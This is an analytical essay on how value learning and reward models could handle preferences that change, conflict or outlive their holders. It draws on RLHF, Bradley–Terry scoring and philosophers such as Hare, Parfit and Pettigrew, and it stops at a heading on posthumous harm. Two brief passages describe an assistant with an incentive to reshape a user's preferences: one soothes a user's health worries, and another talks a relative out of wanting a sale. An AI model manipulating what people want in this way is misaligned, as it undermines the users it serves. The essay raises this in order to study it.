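# Counting changed, conflicting and posthumous preferences in value learning

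## What is learned, and the two dates every preference carries

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from their choices, ratings or words, so that an AI system can act on it. Part of the motive is practical. Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that an objective covering everything people care about is very hard to write down precisely, and that a powerful system pursuing an almost-right one could do great harm. Learning the objective from people avoids having to write it down. But people change their minds and disagree with one another, and some die while their answers stay on file.

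Suppose a family asks an AI assistant what to do with a house, and the assistant's files hold three statements about it. In 2016 Ida wrote heatedly that the house she grew up in must never go to strangers, but she no longer minds either way. Her mother, who died in 2023, left a note asking that the house stay in the family. Ida's brother Tom wants to sell it this year. Rønnow-Rasmussen poses a similar puzzle in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, in which Tom is indifferent and his sister, once strongly against a sale, now mildly favours one. In both versions everyone can agree on the facts and still not know how to treat the old wishes.

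### From answers to scores

The "value" in value learning can mean several things. Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI could follow: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their choices reveal, the preferences they would have with better information and reasoning, their interests, and their moral values. Technical researchers have mostly settled on preferences. They assume that a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, can represent what a person prefers (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). Inverse reinforcement learning estimates this function from observed behaviour, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chat assistants, estimates it from stated comparisons.

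In RLHF, people look at two candidate answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers use these picks to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores answers by how much it predicts people will prefer them. They then train the AI system to produce answers with high scores. The usual link between picks and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. If options *a* and *b* have scores *r(a)* and *r(b)*, the probability that a person picks *a* is

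$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. The formula is the two-option case of Boltzmann rationality, a more general model in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where *U* is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. For two options with β set to 1, dividing the numerator and denominator of the probability by the term for *a* gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

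Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If the three statements about the house are entered as three comparisons, two favour keeping it and one favours selling. The best fit then gives "keep" a two-thirds probability of being chosen, which puts its score ln 2, or about 0.69, above that of "sell". A system that chooses the option with the higher score keeps the house, although no living person wants that.

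Only the difference between the two scores carries information. Scores of 0.69 and 0 fit these records exactly as well as 100.69 and 100, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, warns against taking a raw score for an absolute utility. It treats the reward model as a proxy that the data leave underdetermined wherever comparisons are missing. The records also don't show how strongly Ida felt in 2016, because each comparison counts the same regardless of how strongly the person felt, and strength shows only in how often people choose the same way.

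The dates are also missing. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) sets out the standard notation, in which a preference dataset is a list of triples of prompt, winning response and losing response. The triples don't record who chose or when. This may do little harm for much of today's training data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that the people who label RLHF data mostly judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, and someone who marks a reply as helpful is not asking for anything in their own life. But Ida and her mother were asking for things in their own lives, and an assistant that serves the same family for years will collect many statements like theirs.

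### When a preference is held, and what time it is about

Moral philosophers have studied the missing dates for decades. The British philosopher R. M. Hare defended preference utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he distinguished the time when someone holds a preference from the time the preference is about.

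Rønnow-Rasmussen's book on Hare, *Logic Fact and representation*, illustrates the scheme with a smoker. He wants a cigarette now, which is a now-for-now preference. In an hour he will want another, which is a then-for-then preference. He may also want, now, to have the willpower to refuse that later cigarette. Hare calls this a now-for-then preference, or now-for-later when the "then" is in the future. Hare's "requirement of prudence" favoured preferences whose two dates coincide, so it put the future craving ahead of the present wish for willpower, a result few smokers trying to quit would call prudent. Hare introduced the requirement as a simplifying assumption and later said that his theory could do without it. He also set aside preferences that people no longer hold.

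Rønnow-Rasmussen discusses those preferences. A now-for-later preference can become a past-for-now preference, one held in the past about the present, when time passes and its holder gives it up. The "now" can span years, so a wish about what happens to a house over that time qualifies. Most of what people once wanted does not qualify, because it concerned a time that has passed. Nothing anyone does today can change whether Ida got what she wanted for supper one evening in 2016. Here, "past preference" means only a preference that is no longer held but whose object lies in the present or future. A posthumous preference is a past preference whose holder has died. A past preference *persists* if it still counts after its holder drops it or dies, and *lapses* if it stops counting then.

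| Statement | Time held | Time it is about | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida: keep the house | 2016, since dropped | 2016 onwards, including now | Past-for-now |
| Her mother: keep the house | Until her death in 2023 | After her death, including now | Past-for-now, posthumous |
| Tom: sell the house | Now | Now | Now-for-now |

A timestamp on each record would supply only the first date, because the second depends on what the person meant. Ida's "never" covers the present day, whereas a request in 2016 to hold off selling until the roof was sound would have expired once the roof was repaired.

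### Getting what one wanted, and feeling that one has

Rønnow-Rasmussen considers an argument that nothing done this year could fulfil a wish that Ida gave up long ago, because fulfilment is a relation between a preference and its object, both must exist for the relation to hold, and her preference no longer exists. He replies that on this account wanting things for later would have no real point. People do say that they want to give money to Oxfam next year even if selfishness has changed their minds by then, and everyone understands what it would be to carry out a deathbed wish. He sides with the American philosopher Richard Brandt, who holds that for a desire to be fulfilled is simply "for the desired event to occur".

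Felt satisfaction, the pleasure or relief of finding that one has got what one wanted, is a different event, and either can happen without the other. Rønnow-Rasmussen imagines wanting the rhino to survive and never learning that the last ones have just died. His wish is frustrated, but his experience doesn't change. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart imagines a machine that feeds its user enjoyable illusions, so that the user feels satisfied without having got what they wanted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare thought it an advantage of his theory that it could give weight to a preference for staying out of the machine.

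Keeping the house would fulfil both old wishes but satisfy neither person, because Ida no longer cares and her mother is dead. After a change of mind or a death, a preference can still be fulfilled in Brandt's sense, but its fulfilment can't bring felt satisfaction. The timing of a system's questions therefore matters. An assistant that judges its advice by asking people afterwards how content they are measures only felt satisfaction, so past preferences stop counting by default, without anyone having argued that they should.

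Many present wishes are also independent of experience. Hare, borrowing a term from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, called a preference external if it is for something other than the experiences of the person who has it. Rønnow-Rasmussen wants his daughters to be happy whether or not he will know that they are. By contrast, a wish to *know* whether the neighbour has had an accident concerns one's own experience. A dying man's wish for a particular burial place is both external and now-for-later.

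The two classifications overlap only partly. A dropped preference may still concern its holder's experiences. For example, Ida might have wanted at thirty to spend her fiftieth birthday in Venice, and she could still go. If death ends experience, a posthumous preference cannot concern experiences its holder has yet to have, so every posthumous preference that can still come true is external. A designer who leaves out external preferences, perhaps to stop people's views on their neighbours' diets or sex lives from counting, therefore also leaves out the dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a narrower exclusion, which would count the pharaoh Cheops' desire for a big funeral, because it is about Cheops, but exclude external desires that make no essential reference to the person who has them.

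### The static-preference assumption

Scores without dates make sense if people's preferences don't change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this the static-preference assumption and find it throughout current alignment practice, which models a person with a single unchanging reward function. In their example, Alice tells her assistant, for health reasons, to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. A static model gives Alice one reward function and cannot record whether it represents her earlier or later preferences.

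The Bradley–Terry model makes this problem easy to miss because it treats contradictory answers as noise around one underlying score. If Ida had chosen "keep" ten times in 2016 and "sell" ten times this year, the model would give both options equal scores, as it would for someone who had never cared and answered at random.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that the assumption is reasonable over short periods, but say it fails over longer ones because people learn and reflect, adapt to what is available to them, drift, and sometimes deliberately set out to acquire new tastes. What counts as a short period depends on what is being measured. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a person scores an AI agent's behaviour live, and the method compares scores only within five-second windows because the person's standard of judgement shifts over longer periods. Such a shift need not mean that what the person wants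 has changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) comes closer to measuring a change in what people want. It trained models on participants' answers up to one point and tested them on batches of later answers. For one group of participants, the models' errors grew over time in three of the four settings.

Research has begun to drop the assumption that preferences stay fixed. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes inferring a person's reward function afresh from a few recent examples instead of retraining the reward model, as is current practice. *PEARL* (2026) tests a learning method on simulated drift, in which the preferences of 75% of users shift towards their opposites over three rounds of training and then stay fixed for seven. By the last round, the method scores 3.6 points higher than a greedy baseline, which does not explore. The test leaves out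 endless drift on the assumption that real people's preferences settle after a transition, which the experiment does not show.

Methods like these better predict what people want today. Using them to decide what a system should do also means adopting a rule that a new preference replaces the old one and every past preference stops counting. Hardly anyone would object to that rule for film recommendations, but Ida's family is disputing it, and philosophers have argued over past preferences without agreeing.

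Assuming that preferences are static also rules out the possibility that a system changes them, so the question of whether it may do so never comes up. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice's assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. They build decision models with changing reward functions to expose such incentives.

### What an aggregation rule has to settle

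Aggregation means combining many preferences, from different people or different times, into one ranking or score. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, gives a simple example. A teacher would like to cycle to work on a fine day, with strength 4. Two students are waiting for him and want him to drive, with strengths 3 and 2. Since 4 − 3 − 2 is below zero, he should drive. This calculation assumes that different people's preferences can be measured on a common scale, an assumption Rabinowicz calls highly contentious and grants only for the sake of argument.

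With the same numbers applied to the house, Tom's wish to sell has a weight of 4, Ida's old wish to keep it has 3 and her mother's has 2. If both old wishes persist at full strength, keeping the house wins by 5 to 4. If either lapses, Tom wins. The rule must therefore specify which preferences to count. As Gabriel argues more generally, no amount of data about what people do or believe will establish what ought to count.

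It must also fix their weights. If the two old wishes are discounted equally, keeping the house wins only while each retains more than 80% of its strength. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives the total as a weighted sum, $w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_nU_n$, but the terms stand for people, and the formula doesn't settle whether Ida in 2016 and Ida today are one term or two. Duration complicates the weighting further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, it would seem arbitrary to count a preference twice when two men hold it for a day and once when one man holds it for two days. Yet if duration counts, a long-held wish can outweigh the conflicting one that has replaced it.

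The way frustrated preferences are scored matters when the system can also change what people want. If a frustrated preference scores zero, keeping the house earns 5 and selling it earns 4. If it scores minus its strength, the totals become 1 and −1, so keeping the house is still the better option. But if the assistant keeps the house and also talks Tom out of wanting to sell, the total stays at 5 under the first scoring and rises from 1 to 5 under the second. The second scoring therefore gives the assistant a reason to change Tom's mind, unless his abandoned wish continues to count.

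## How much a preference weighs after its holder changes their mind

Rønnow-Rasmussen sorts the possible rules for past preferences by whether these preferences should never, always or sometimes count on a par with present ones. Two preferences count on a par when strength alone decides which to fulfil. He addresses preference utilitarians, but anyone who thinks that people benefit from getting what they want faces the same question, because they have to say whether someone still benefits from getting something they no longer want.

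In his version of the house case, Tom is indifferent, and his sister used to oppose a sale but now favours one. Suppose her old preference had a strength of 8, her new one has a strength of 2, and nobody else has a preference.

### Never

Most people would probably tell Tom to sell. Brandt thought it strange for someone to decide what to do for himself based partly on what he wanted ten years earlier, and used this against versions of utilitarianism that aim at satisfying desires. Hare imagined that, as a young classicist about to start a doctorate, he was offered a job driving trains, his ambition as a small boy. Pettigrew (2018) quotes both passages in *Choosing for Changing Selves* and complains that people who use such examples only remark on how odd it would be to consult a discarded value, without asking what reasons someone might have for doing so.

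Rønnow-Rasmussen looks for a reason behind the intuition. Rabinowicz suggested one possible reason, which is to treat utilitarian concern for others as an extension of people's concern for themselves. If people's concern for themselves covers only the future, so will their concern for everyone else. But it is unclear why a fact about human psychology should settle the moral question, and Rabinowicz admitted it is hard to say why nobody should identify with a person in the past.

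If only felt satisfaction has value, the sister's old wish counts for nothing, because fulfilling it can no longer bring her any. Rønnow-Rasmussen sees two problems with this theory of value. First, if pleasure is what matters, there is no obvious reason to count only the pleasure that comes from fulfilled preferences, and anyone who counts other pleasures too has given up pure preference utilitarianism. The greater problem is that external preferences, such as his wish for his daughters' happiness, would count only so far as they brought their holders pleasure. He suspects that people have many such preferences and are especially reluctant to give them up.

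He thinks Hare overlooked this drawback when replying to Rabinowicz in 1989. If so, Hare was in an awkward position, because he also wanted his theory to respect a wish to stay out of Smart's illusion machine. Designers who judge an assistant by its users' later contentment face the same problem. They leave out past preferences, and also what users want today for their children, unless the users hear how things turn out.

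### Always

The alternative is to value fulfilment itself, felt or unfelt. This gives the right answer about the daughters, but it also implies that Tom should keep the house, because 8 is more than 2. Rønnow-Rasmussen expects many people to reject that. Tom would make his sister feel frustrated now for the sake of a wish she no longer has.

There may be other reasons to respect old wishes. People make plans for their later selves, and it might be good to teach everyone to give such plans some weight. Rønnow-Rasmussen sets these reasons aside because they concern the effects of honouring old wishes, and he wants to know whether fulfilling an abandoned wish has any value of its own.

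His objection to "always" relies on felt frustration, though, which is close to the standard he has just rejected as too narrow. Suppose Tom's sister lives abroad and would never learn what he did with the house. Nobody would feel frustrated either way, and the only conflict left would be between an old external wish and a new one. Rønnow-Rasmussen concedes in a note that he is less sure what to say about such conflicts. His other test case is a choice between a world where living beings get the experiences they want and a world with no living beings, only the things its former inhabitants wanted to exist. If the old wishes are stronger in total, treating them on a par with the wishes of the living means choosing the empty world, which he finds hard to accept.

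### Sometimes, and Parfit's conditional preferences

The remaining answer is that past preferences count fully in some cases and for less, or nothing, in others. This answer needs a principle for telling the cases apart, and the philosopher Derek Parfit seems to offer one. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes desires that are "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". Someone who wants fish for dinner tomorrow usually wants it only if they will still want it tomorrow. If they change their mind, the condition fails, so serving them meat doesn't frustrate the earlier desire.

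Parfit seems to have had in mind mainly desires whose fulfilment people expect to enjoy or whose frustration they expect to find distressing. Ida's wish for a birthday in Venice was probably of this kind, and conditional on her still wanting it. But Parfit also gives a counterexample from his own life, which Pettigrew quotes. As a young man he most wanted to be a poet, and this desire was not conditional on his continuing to have it. Alice's instruction to her assistant, in the example from Carroll and colleagues, is an even clearer counterexample, because she expected to make the requests for unhealthy food that she told it to refuse.

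How many past preferences this removes depends on how many were conditional. Parfit thought that many desires are conditional. Rønnow-Rasmussen suspects that few are, because a conditional preference is a wish for something *given that* one will still wish for it, and people may rarely have anything so complicated in mind. A change of mind doesn't show that the earlier desire was conditional, since the person may have kept it and acquired a stronger one. If that is what happened to Tom's sister, her wish to keep the house is a weak present preference rather than a past one, and Tom should count it at its current strength.

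Parfit's distinction identifies some preferences that no longer exist after a change of mind, but it gives no reason to discount those that remain. External preferences mostly remain. For example, a parent's wish for their children to be happy doesn't usually depend on the parent continuing to want it. Some preferences about a person's own life also remain, like Parfit's wish to be a poet. When someone states a long-range wish, an assistant could at least find out which kind it is by asking whether they would want it carried out even if they later changed their mind. If the assistant waited years to ask, the person might no longer remember.

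One could discount the preferences that remain. Brandt seems to have had this in mind when he wrote that in some cases it is plausible not to "ignore past desires altogether", but Rønnow-Rasmussen can't find anywhere that Brandt explains how much weight they keep. A simpler proposal is to count a past preference only when no present preference conflicts with it. Rønnow-Rasmussen rejects this because he agrees with the philosopher G. E. Moore that a thing's intrinsic value depends on its own nature. On this view, if fulfilling the sister's old wish is valuable when she has become indifferent, it must be equally valuable when she has come to want the opposite. Readers who don't share Moore's view could still accept the proposal.

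Rønnow-Rasmussen suggests treating the fulfilment of each preference as a distinct kind of value and judging each case on its merits. He admits that no utilitarian can accept this, since the values would no longer add up to a total, and concludes that preference utilitarianism has a serious problem. But the philosopher Krister Bykvist holds that preference utilitarians can avoid the problem without excluding past preferences merely because they are past.

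### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew approaches the matter from the theory of rational choice. He wants to know how one person should decide when their values have changed or are going to change. His answer, the Aggregate Utility Solution, is to treat the person as a group whose members are their past, present and future selves, and to choose on the group's behalf. Here a utility is a number for how strongly a self values an outcome. The value of an option *a* is

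$$V(a) = \sum_{s} P^{a}(s) \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{s,i}\, U^{a}_{s,i}(w^{s})$$

Each state *s* describes a way the world might go, $w^s$, and the person's utilities at every time from 1 to *n* if it goes that way. $U^{a}_{s,i}(w^{s})$ is the utility that the self at time *i* gives to that world when the person has chosen *a*, and $\alpha_{s,i}$ is that self's weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1 within each state. $P^a(s)$ is the probability that the person now gives to the state, supposing they choose *a*.

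The formula pools utilities from different times but uses only present probabilities. Pettigrew leaves out past probabilities because, he argues, a person's present beliefs, if rational, already take account of what their past selves knew. On his view, though, a new set of values doesn't contain the old set as evidence, so a past self could complain if the formula left out its values.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. His utilities imply that she now slightly prefers self-direction to conformity, and conservation offers more self-direction. (He describes her as having the opposite preference, but gives conservation the higher utility.) If she joins the police, however, her values will probably shift to suit the job. Each of her selves assigns the following utility to the career she actually pursues.

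| Career | Past self | Present self | Future self in that career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Conservation | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose she gives her past self no weight, her present self a weight of α, and her future self a weight of 1 − α. The police career scores 3α + 10(1 − α), or 10 − 7α, and conservation scores 5 whatever the weights are. She should join the police if α is below 5/7, or about 0.71, and choose conservation if it is above. With the same utilities, the police career scores 6.5 at α = 0.5 and 4.4 at α = 0.8, so changing the weights alone reverses the choice.

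The same thing happens with Tom's sister. If only her past and present selves count, keeping the house wins whenever the past self has more than a fifth of the total weight, because the options tie at exactly a fifth (8 × 0.2 = 2 × 0.8). Rønnow-Rasmussen's "never" corresponds to giving the past self zero weight, and his "always" to giving each self half. The formula is therefore compatible with all three of his answers, but it lets us state a discount exactly and see which decisions depend on it.

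If Aneri became an officer, she would give the conservation career a utility of only 1, but that number isn't used in the calculation because each future self judges only the life it belongs to. Bykvist defends a related restriction in *Prudence for Changing Selves*. His example is someone considering marriage who knows that they will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. He argues that how a person would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant to what they should prudently do. Changing preferences also cause problems for the idea of well-being. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that people risk incoherence if they hold both that a person's preferences determine what is *better* for that person and that the person's desires determine what is *good* for them.

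Pettigrew defends averaging on the grounds that a compromise should be no further than necessary from the attitudes it combines. In one of his examples, three people give the cinema and darts utilities of 3 and 6, 8 and 9, and 6 and 3. A group verdict of 6 and 1 would be a bad compromise, because 6 and 4 is closer to all three. He argues that distance between attitudes should work like ordinary distance between points. If it does, then for any verdict that isn't a weighted average, some other verdict is closer to everyone. No weighted average has this defect, so the argument supports averaging but not any particular weights.

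The method can also give different answers when someone describes the same decision in more detail. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. All his selves give adopting her a utility of 2 and not adopting her a utility of 1, so by this method he should adopt her. He then splits adoption into two outcomes, one where Sophie is an introvert and one where she is an extrovert. His later selves' utilities for these outcomes range from −10 to 6 as he learns more about her, although each later self still values adoption at 2 overall. With equal weights, adoption now scores 0, so he shouldn't adopt her. The answers differ because each later self reached its 2 using its own probabilities, while the formula uses his present ones.

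Pettigrew replies that the calculation should use a description detailed enough to include everything any of the selves ever cares about. Adding detail would then change nobody's utilities. This gives a definite answer in principle, but a person who expects their values to change may not know what they will come to care about, and neither will an assistant advising them.

### Putting two selves on one scale

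All of these sums assume that a utility of 10 for one self means the same as a utility of 10 for another. The usual way of measuring utilities doesn't guarantee this. It assigns numbers, say 0 and 1, to the worst and best outcomes a person can think of, then compares other outcomes with gambles between those two. If Aneri is indifferent between getting an outcome for sure and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the sure outcome has a utility of 0.7. But the 0 and 1 are arbitrary, so averaging two selves' utilities without a common scale is like averaging Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures. The error can determine which option wins. If the future officer's 10 were only a 4 on the present Aneri's scale, conservation would win at every weighting.

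Setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 doesn't solve the problem. Pettigrew imagines a man, Michael, who keeps thinking of worse and worse outcomes. Each becomes his new 0, which raises the utility of other outcomes, such as eating a lemon ice cream, even though he likes it no more than before.

Another proposal looks for outcomes that a person values equally before and after the change. Aneri might say that becoming an officer hasn't changed how much she values chocolate or vanilla ice cream. But she eats ice cream in a life that also contains a career, and she now values that life differently, so only the strength of her preference for chocolate over vanilla has stayed the same. This fixes the size of a unit on the two scales but not where zero is. Since the officer exists only if Aneri joins the police, moving the officer's zero would raise or lower the value of the police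 career without changing the value of conservation.

Pettigrew's solution is to compare the change in how much someone values an outcome with a difference between two of their earlier valuations. Suppose that, before the change, Aneri gave a police career with vanilla ice cream a utility of 2 and one with chocolate a utility of 3. Afterwards, she judges that her valuation of the chocolate version has risen by as much as chocolate used to exceed vanilla, so its new utility is 4 on the old scale. A second judgement of the same kind, about a different outcome, fixes the unit and zero of her new scale relative to the old one. He thinks it reasonable to expect people to make such comparisons, since they need only compare differences, not judge the absolute strength of a desire.

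That may be reasonable for ice cream. It is harder to justify for a wish like Ida's, because only Ida can compare how she felt about the house in 2016 with how she feels today, and she no longer minds. She might easily underestimate how much she used to care. Records of her choices don't help, since they contain no comparisons across time. The judgements would have to come from Ida, preferably while she still remembers both states of mind.

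### Paul's transformative experiences

Aneri has a further difficulty, because she must decide before she has become an officer. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the American philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences can't be evaluated in advance. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it. The standard example is Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but doesn't know what it is like to see red, because she has lived in a black-and-white room. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's values. Becoming a parent can be transformative in both ways.

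Suppose someone is deciding whether to apply to adopt. To work out the expected utility of applying, they need to know how much they would value being a parent. That depends partly on what being a parent is like for them, which they can find out only by becoming one. Paul concludes that they cannot make the decision rationally in the usual way. She proposes that they choose according to how much they value discovering what the new life is like, whether or not they would enjoy it. Pettigrew objects that this ignores nearly everything that matters about the choice, and that one might as well consider only its moral value or only its aesthetic value.

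He prefers to treat the unknown utility like any other uncertain fact. He supposes that 10% of parents give parenthood a utility of 10, 60% give it 3, and 30% give it −12. Someone with no better evidence can use these figures as their own probabilities. The expected utility of becoming a parent is then 1 + 1.8 − 3.6 = −0.8. They should apply only if remaining childless has a lower utility than that.

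Paul thinks that a person who decided like this would be alienated from their own choice, facing a future determined by "Big Data or Big Morality" instead of deliberating for themselves. Pettigrew answers that someone who asks other parents is consulting evidence about their own values, because other people's experiences are evidence of what theirs would be like. He says that someone who follows society's moral norms because they can't make up their own mind is not consulting such evidence. The philosopher Sarah Moss raises a related worry, that such probabilities fall short of knowledge, and Pettigrew replies that requiring knowledge sets the standard too high.

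His answer to Paul seems right about prediction. A system that estimates what a new parent will want from what other parents want is using real evidence, although the average of −0.8 doesn't show that 70% of the parents in his example are glad of the experience. But better prediction doesn't address the change of values. Someone who dreads being a parent now, but knows for certain that they would love it, would still have to decide how much their future self should count.

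Waiting to see whether they approve afterwards doesn't help either. In a later paper on nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how options are presented, Pettigrew takes up a problem that Cass Sunstein and Paul raised. If a nudge leads to a personally transformative experience, the person may approve of the nudge afterwards only because the experience changed their values.

### Where the weights come from

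Not all philosophers agree that past preferences should have zero weight. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) describes a prudent life as one spent coordinating and satisfying one's past, present and future desires as well as possible. *Prudence and past selves* (2017) argues that people can benefit their past selves in at least two ways, and that traditional accounts of prudence cannot easily accommodate this.

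Pettigrew thinks that rationality alone imposes few constraints on the weights. He offers considerations a person may take into account, most of them versions of Parfit's idea that people should care more about the selves to whom they are closely connected. Two selves may be connected by shared memories and beliefs, by shared values, or by sacrifices that one made and the other benefits from. He denies that anyone must weight all their selves equally, since that could alienate them from their own decisions. Equal weights would also make changes of mind slow to take effect. If every year counted as one self, a person who had held a wish for twenty years would have to hold the opposite wish, just as strongly, for more than twenty years before it prevailed.

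Giving past preferences no weight has the opposite fault, because only the preferences held after the latest change count, however that change came about. A forum post, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, describes a pill that makes a happy person abandon their career, goals and loved ones but increases their lifetime well-being. The post argues that taking it could be worse for someone who would prefer to honour their present attachments. If past preferences get no weight, those attachments stop counting as soon as the pill takes effect.

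The best-known argument that past values must sometimes count is a deathbed case, which Brandt attributes to Parfit and James Griffin. In Pettigrew's version, Bill, a lifelong atheist, has always wanted to face death without the comforts of religion. As he lies dying, he is terrified and wants a priest. If his past values have no weight, he should call one. Brandt thought one could avoid this result by disregarding the deathbed desire because it isn't "ideal". Pettigrew points out that Brandt also disregards Bill's past values, which leaves no basis for deciding whether Bill should call a priest.

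Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't changed and that fear is tempting him to act against them. On that reading, Bill shouldn't call the priest, and we don't need to appeal to his past values to explain why. Pettigrew contrasts him with Brenda, an atheist who undergoes a religious conversion in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on the way home. Few people would object if she called a priest. A system that had only their last requests couldn't tell the two cases apart and would also need information about how each request came about.

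Pettigrew's own argument for giving weight to past preferences uses the example of Blandine, who spent years preparing to be a musician. She practised and studied while her friends went out, and her studies later earned her a place to read physics. Two weeks before she has to choose between the physics course and a friend's band, she stops caring about music. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to the past selves whose sacrifices gave her these options. He also argues that a person who has justly benefited from their past selves' sacrifices has an *obligation* to give those selves' preferences some weight, and more weight if the sacrifices were greater.

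The libertarian Robert Nozick objected to similar principles about groups, arguing that nobody may force a benefit on other people and then demand payment. Pettigrew replies that an obligation can be real even when nobody may enforce it. Another worry is that people might do favours to put others in their debt. Pettigrew answers that such favours are investments, and that an act counts as a sacrifice only if the person doesn't expect a return and wouldn't get one even if everything went as they intended.

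That definition causes trouble for his own example. If Blandine practised in order to become a musician, she was investing in a musical career, and the principle gives her old ambition no claim on her. The ambition has a claim only if she was trying to leave her later self free to choose. The past selves who were most devoted to an aim and worked hardest for it would then be the least likely to have earned it any weight. Ida's letter about the house earns no weight on this argument either, since she gave up almost nothing to write it. If she had spent her savings on the roof, her reason for doing so would matter.

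Pettigrew supports his view of Blandine by comparing her with Roshni, who is deciding whether to go to university. Roshni's late grandmother gave up a great deal for her education and hoped that she would go, and it seems reasonable for Roshni to take that into account. But Blandine, unlike Roshni's grandmother, abandoned her hope. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's past selves didn't abandon anything. They ceased to exist with their values intact, as the grandmother did, and a later self with different values took their place. This reply depends on regarding a person as a series of selves. If Blandine is instead one continuing person who has changed her mind, the comparison fails, because she can release herself from her old ambition, while nobody can now release Roshni from her grandmother's hope.

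## Whether a preference still counts after death

Unlike Ida's old letter about the house, her mother's note can no longer be taken back, so if it counts at all, it counts as written. Some philosophers think selling the house would harm her mother. Others think nothing that happens after a person's death can be good or bad for them, so any reason to respect the note must be something other than her mother's own good.

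Both sides usually assume that people stop existing when they die, since in an afterlife later events could please or distress them in the ordinary way. Heathwood (2026), in *Posthumous Harm*, has the impression that most people, when asked, deny that events after their death could harm or benefit them. Yet two of the three main theories of well-being allow for posthumous harm and benefit. Hedonism rules them out because it treats only pleasure and pain as ultimately good or bad for anyone. Unrestricted desire theories imply that being buried is bad for a man who wanted to be cremated. Objective-list theories, on which some things are good or bad for people whatever their attitudes, can also allow posthumous harm and benefit. If false belief is on the list, someone who dies convinced that a director will win an Oscar next year has one more bad thing in their life if the director loses.

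### Harm that nobody feels

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who did much to start the modern debate in the 1970s, based his case for posthumous harm on harms that living people never notice. The philosopher Thomas Nagel describes a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but are polite to his face. He never finds out, so his life feels no different, but many people think it is going worse than he believes. If they are right, an event can be bad for someone without affecting their experience, so the dead's lack of experience doesn't rule out harm to them.

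Dees (2019), in *Primum Non Nocere Mortuis*, adapts a case in which a former employee sabotages the software company Margaret has built up. Margaret is dying of cancer, so her friends keep the news from her. Her experiences are the same whether the company collapses a few weeks before her death or a few weeks after. If the collapse harms her in the first case, it is hard to see why it wouldn't in the second.

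Another argument compares time with space. People want there to be milk in the fridge before they open the door, and they want a brother in another country to be alive. If they can have preferences about places where they are not, the argument goes, they can also have preferences about times when they do not exist. People care about more than the evidence that will eventually reach them, since they are not indifferent to violence against people they love, even if they would never hear of it. The end of a person's existence may also be a vague boundary, if it depends on how much memory and personality survives, and it seems odd for a preference to lose all its weight at a vague boundary. The comparison does show that people can have preferences about times after their death. Critics can accept that and still object that the person who wants milk exists while the milk is in the fridge, so there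 is someone for it to benefit.

Some critics reject the argument's first step because they hold that an event can be good or bad for a person only if it affects that person's experience. On this view, Nagel's betrayed man is not harmed. The philosopher Ernest Partridge accepts this because he finds no relevant difference between the man and someone who has died, and he is sure that nobody can harm the dead. One might explain the intuition that the man is harmed by the fact that readers know about the betrayal, which makes it hard to judge his life as he lives it. They also may not quite believe that the betrayal will never affect his experience.

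Dees thinks the requirement makes some hard questions too easy. Amy is dying and doesn't know that the son she is proud of is a cocaine addict who has lost his job. Her family may well wonder whether she would rather know. If only experienced harms count, only telling her could make her life worse, so there is nothing to discuss. A defender of the requirement could reply that what others owe a person is separate from what is good for that person, and that Amy's family owe her honesty whether or not silence harms her.

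A desire theorist can also accept that people can be harmed by things they never feel, yet deny that they can be harmed by events after their death. Burkett (2026) notes in *Does AI-Resurrection Harm the Dead?* that some philosophers count a desire only if the person still has it when the desired event happens or fails to happen, partly so that abandoned ambitions don't count. Since nobody has desires after death, this restriction excludes every preference about what happens after one's death.

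Burkett's example is a film, *As Deep as the Grave*, that uses generative AI to include the actor Val Kilmer, who died in 2025 without shooting a scene. Kilmer had accepted the part and, according to his family, very much wanted to be in the film. On an unrestricted desire theory, using his likeness fulfils his wish, while using the likeness of an actor who had refused would harm him. With the restriction, neither actor's wish affects whether the film harms him.

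If a person's preferences still count after death, someone has to decide which ones. Burkett imagines a man who wants cremation all his life and switches to burial in his last five minutes. Stemplowska says in *Duties to the Dead* that she doesn't know whether to go by a person's final preferences or the ones they held longest. An assistant can always obey the latest instruction while its user is alive to correct it, but once the user dies, that rule makes whatever they happened to say last permanent.

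### Who suffers the harm, and when

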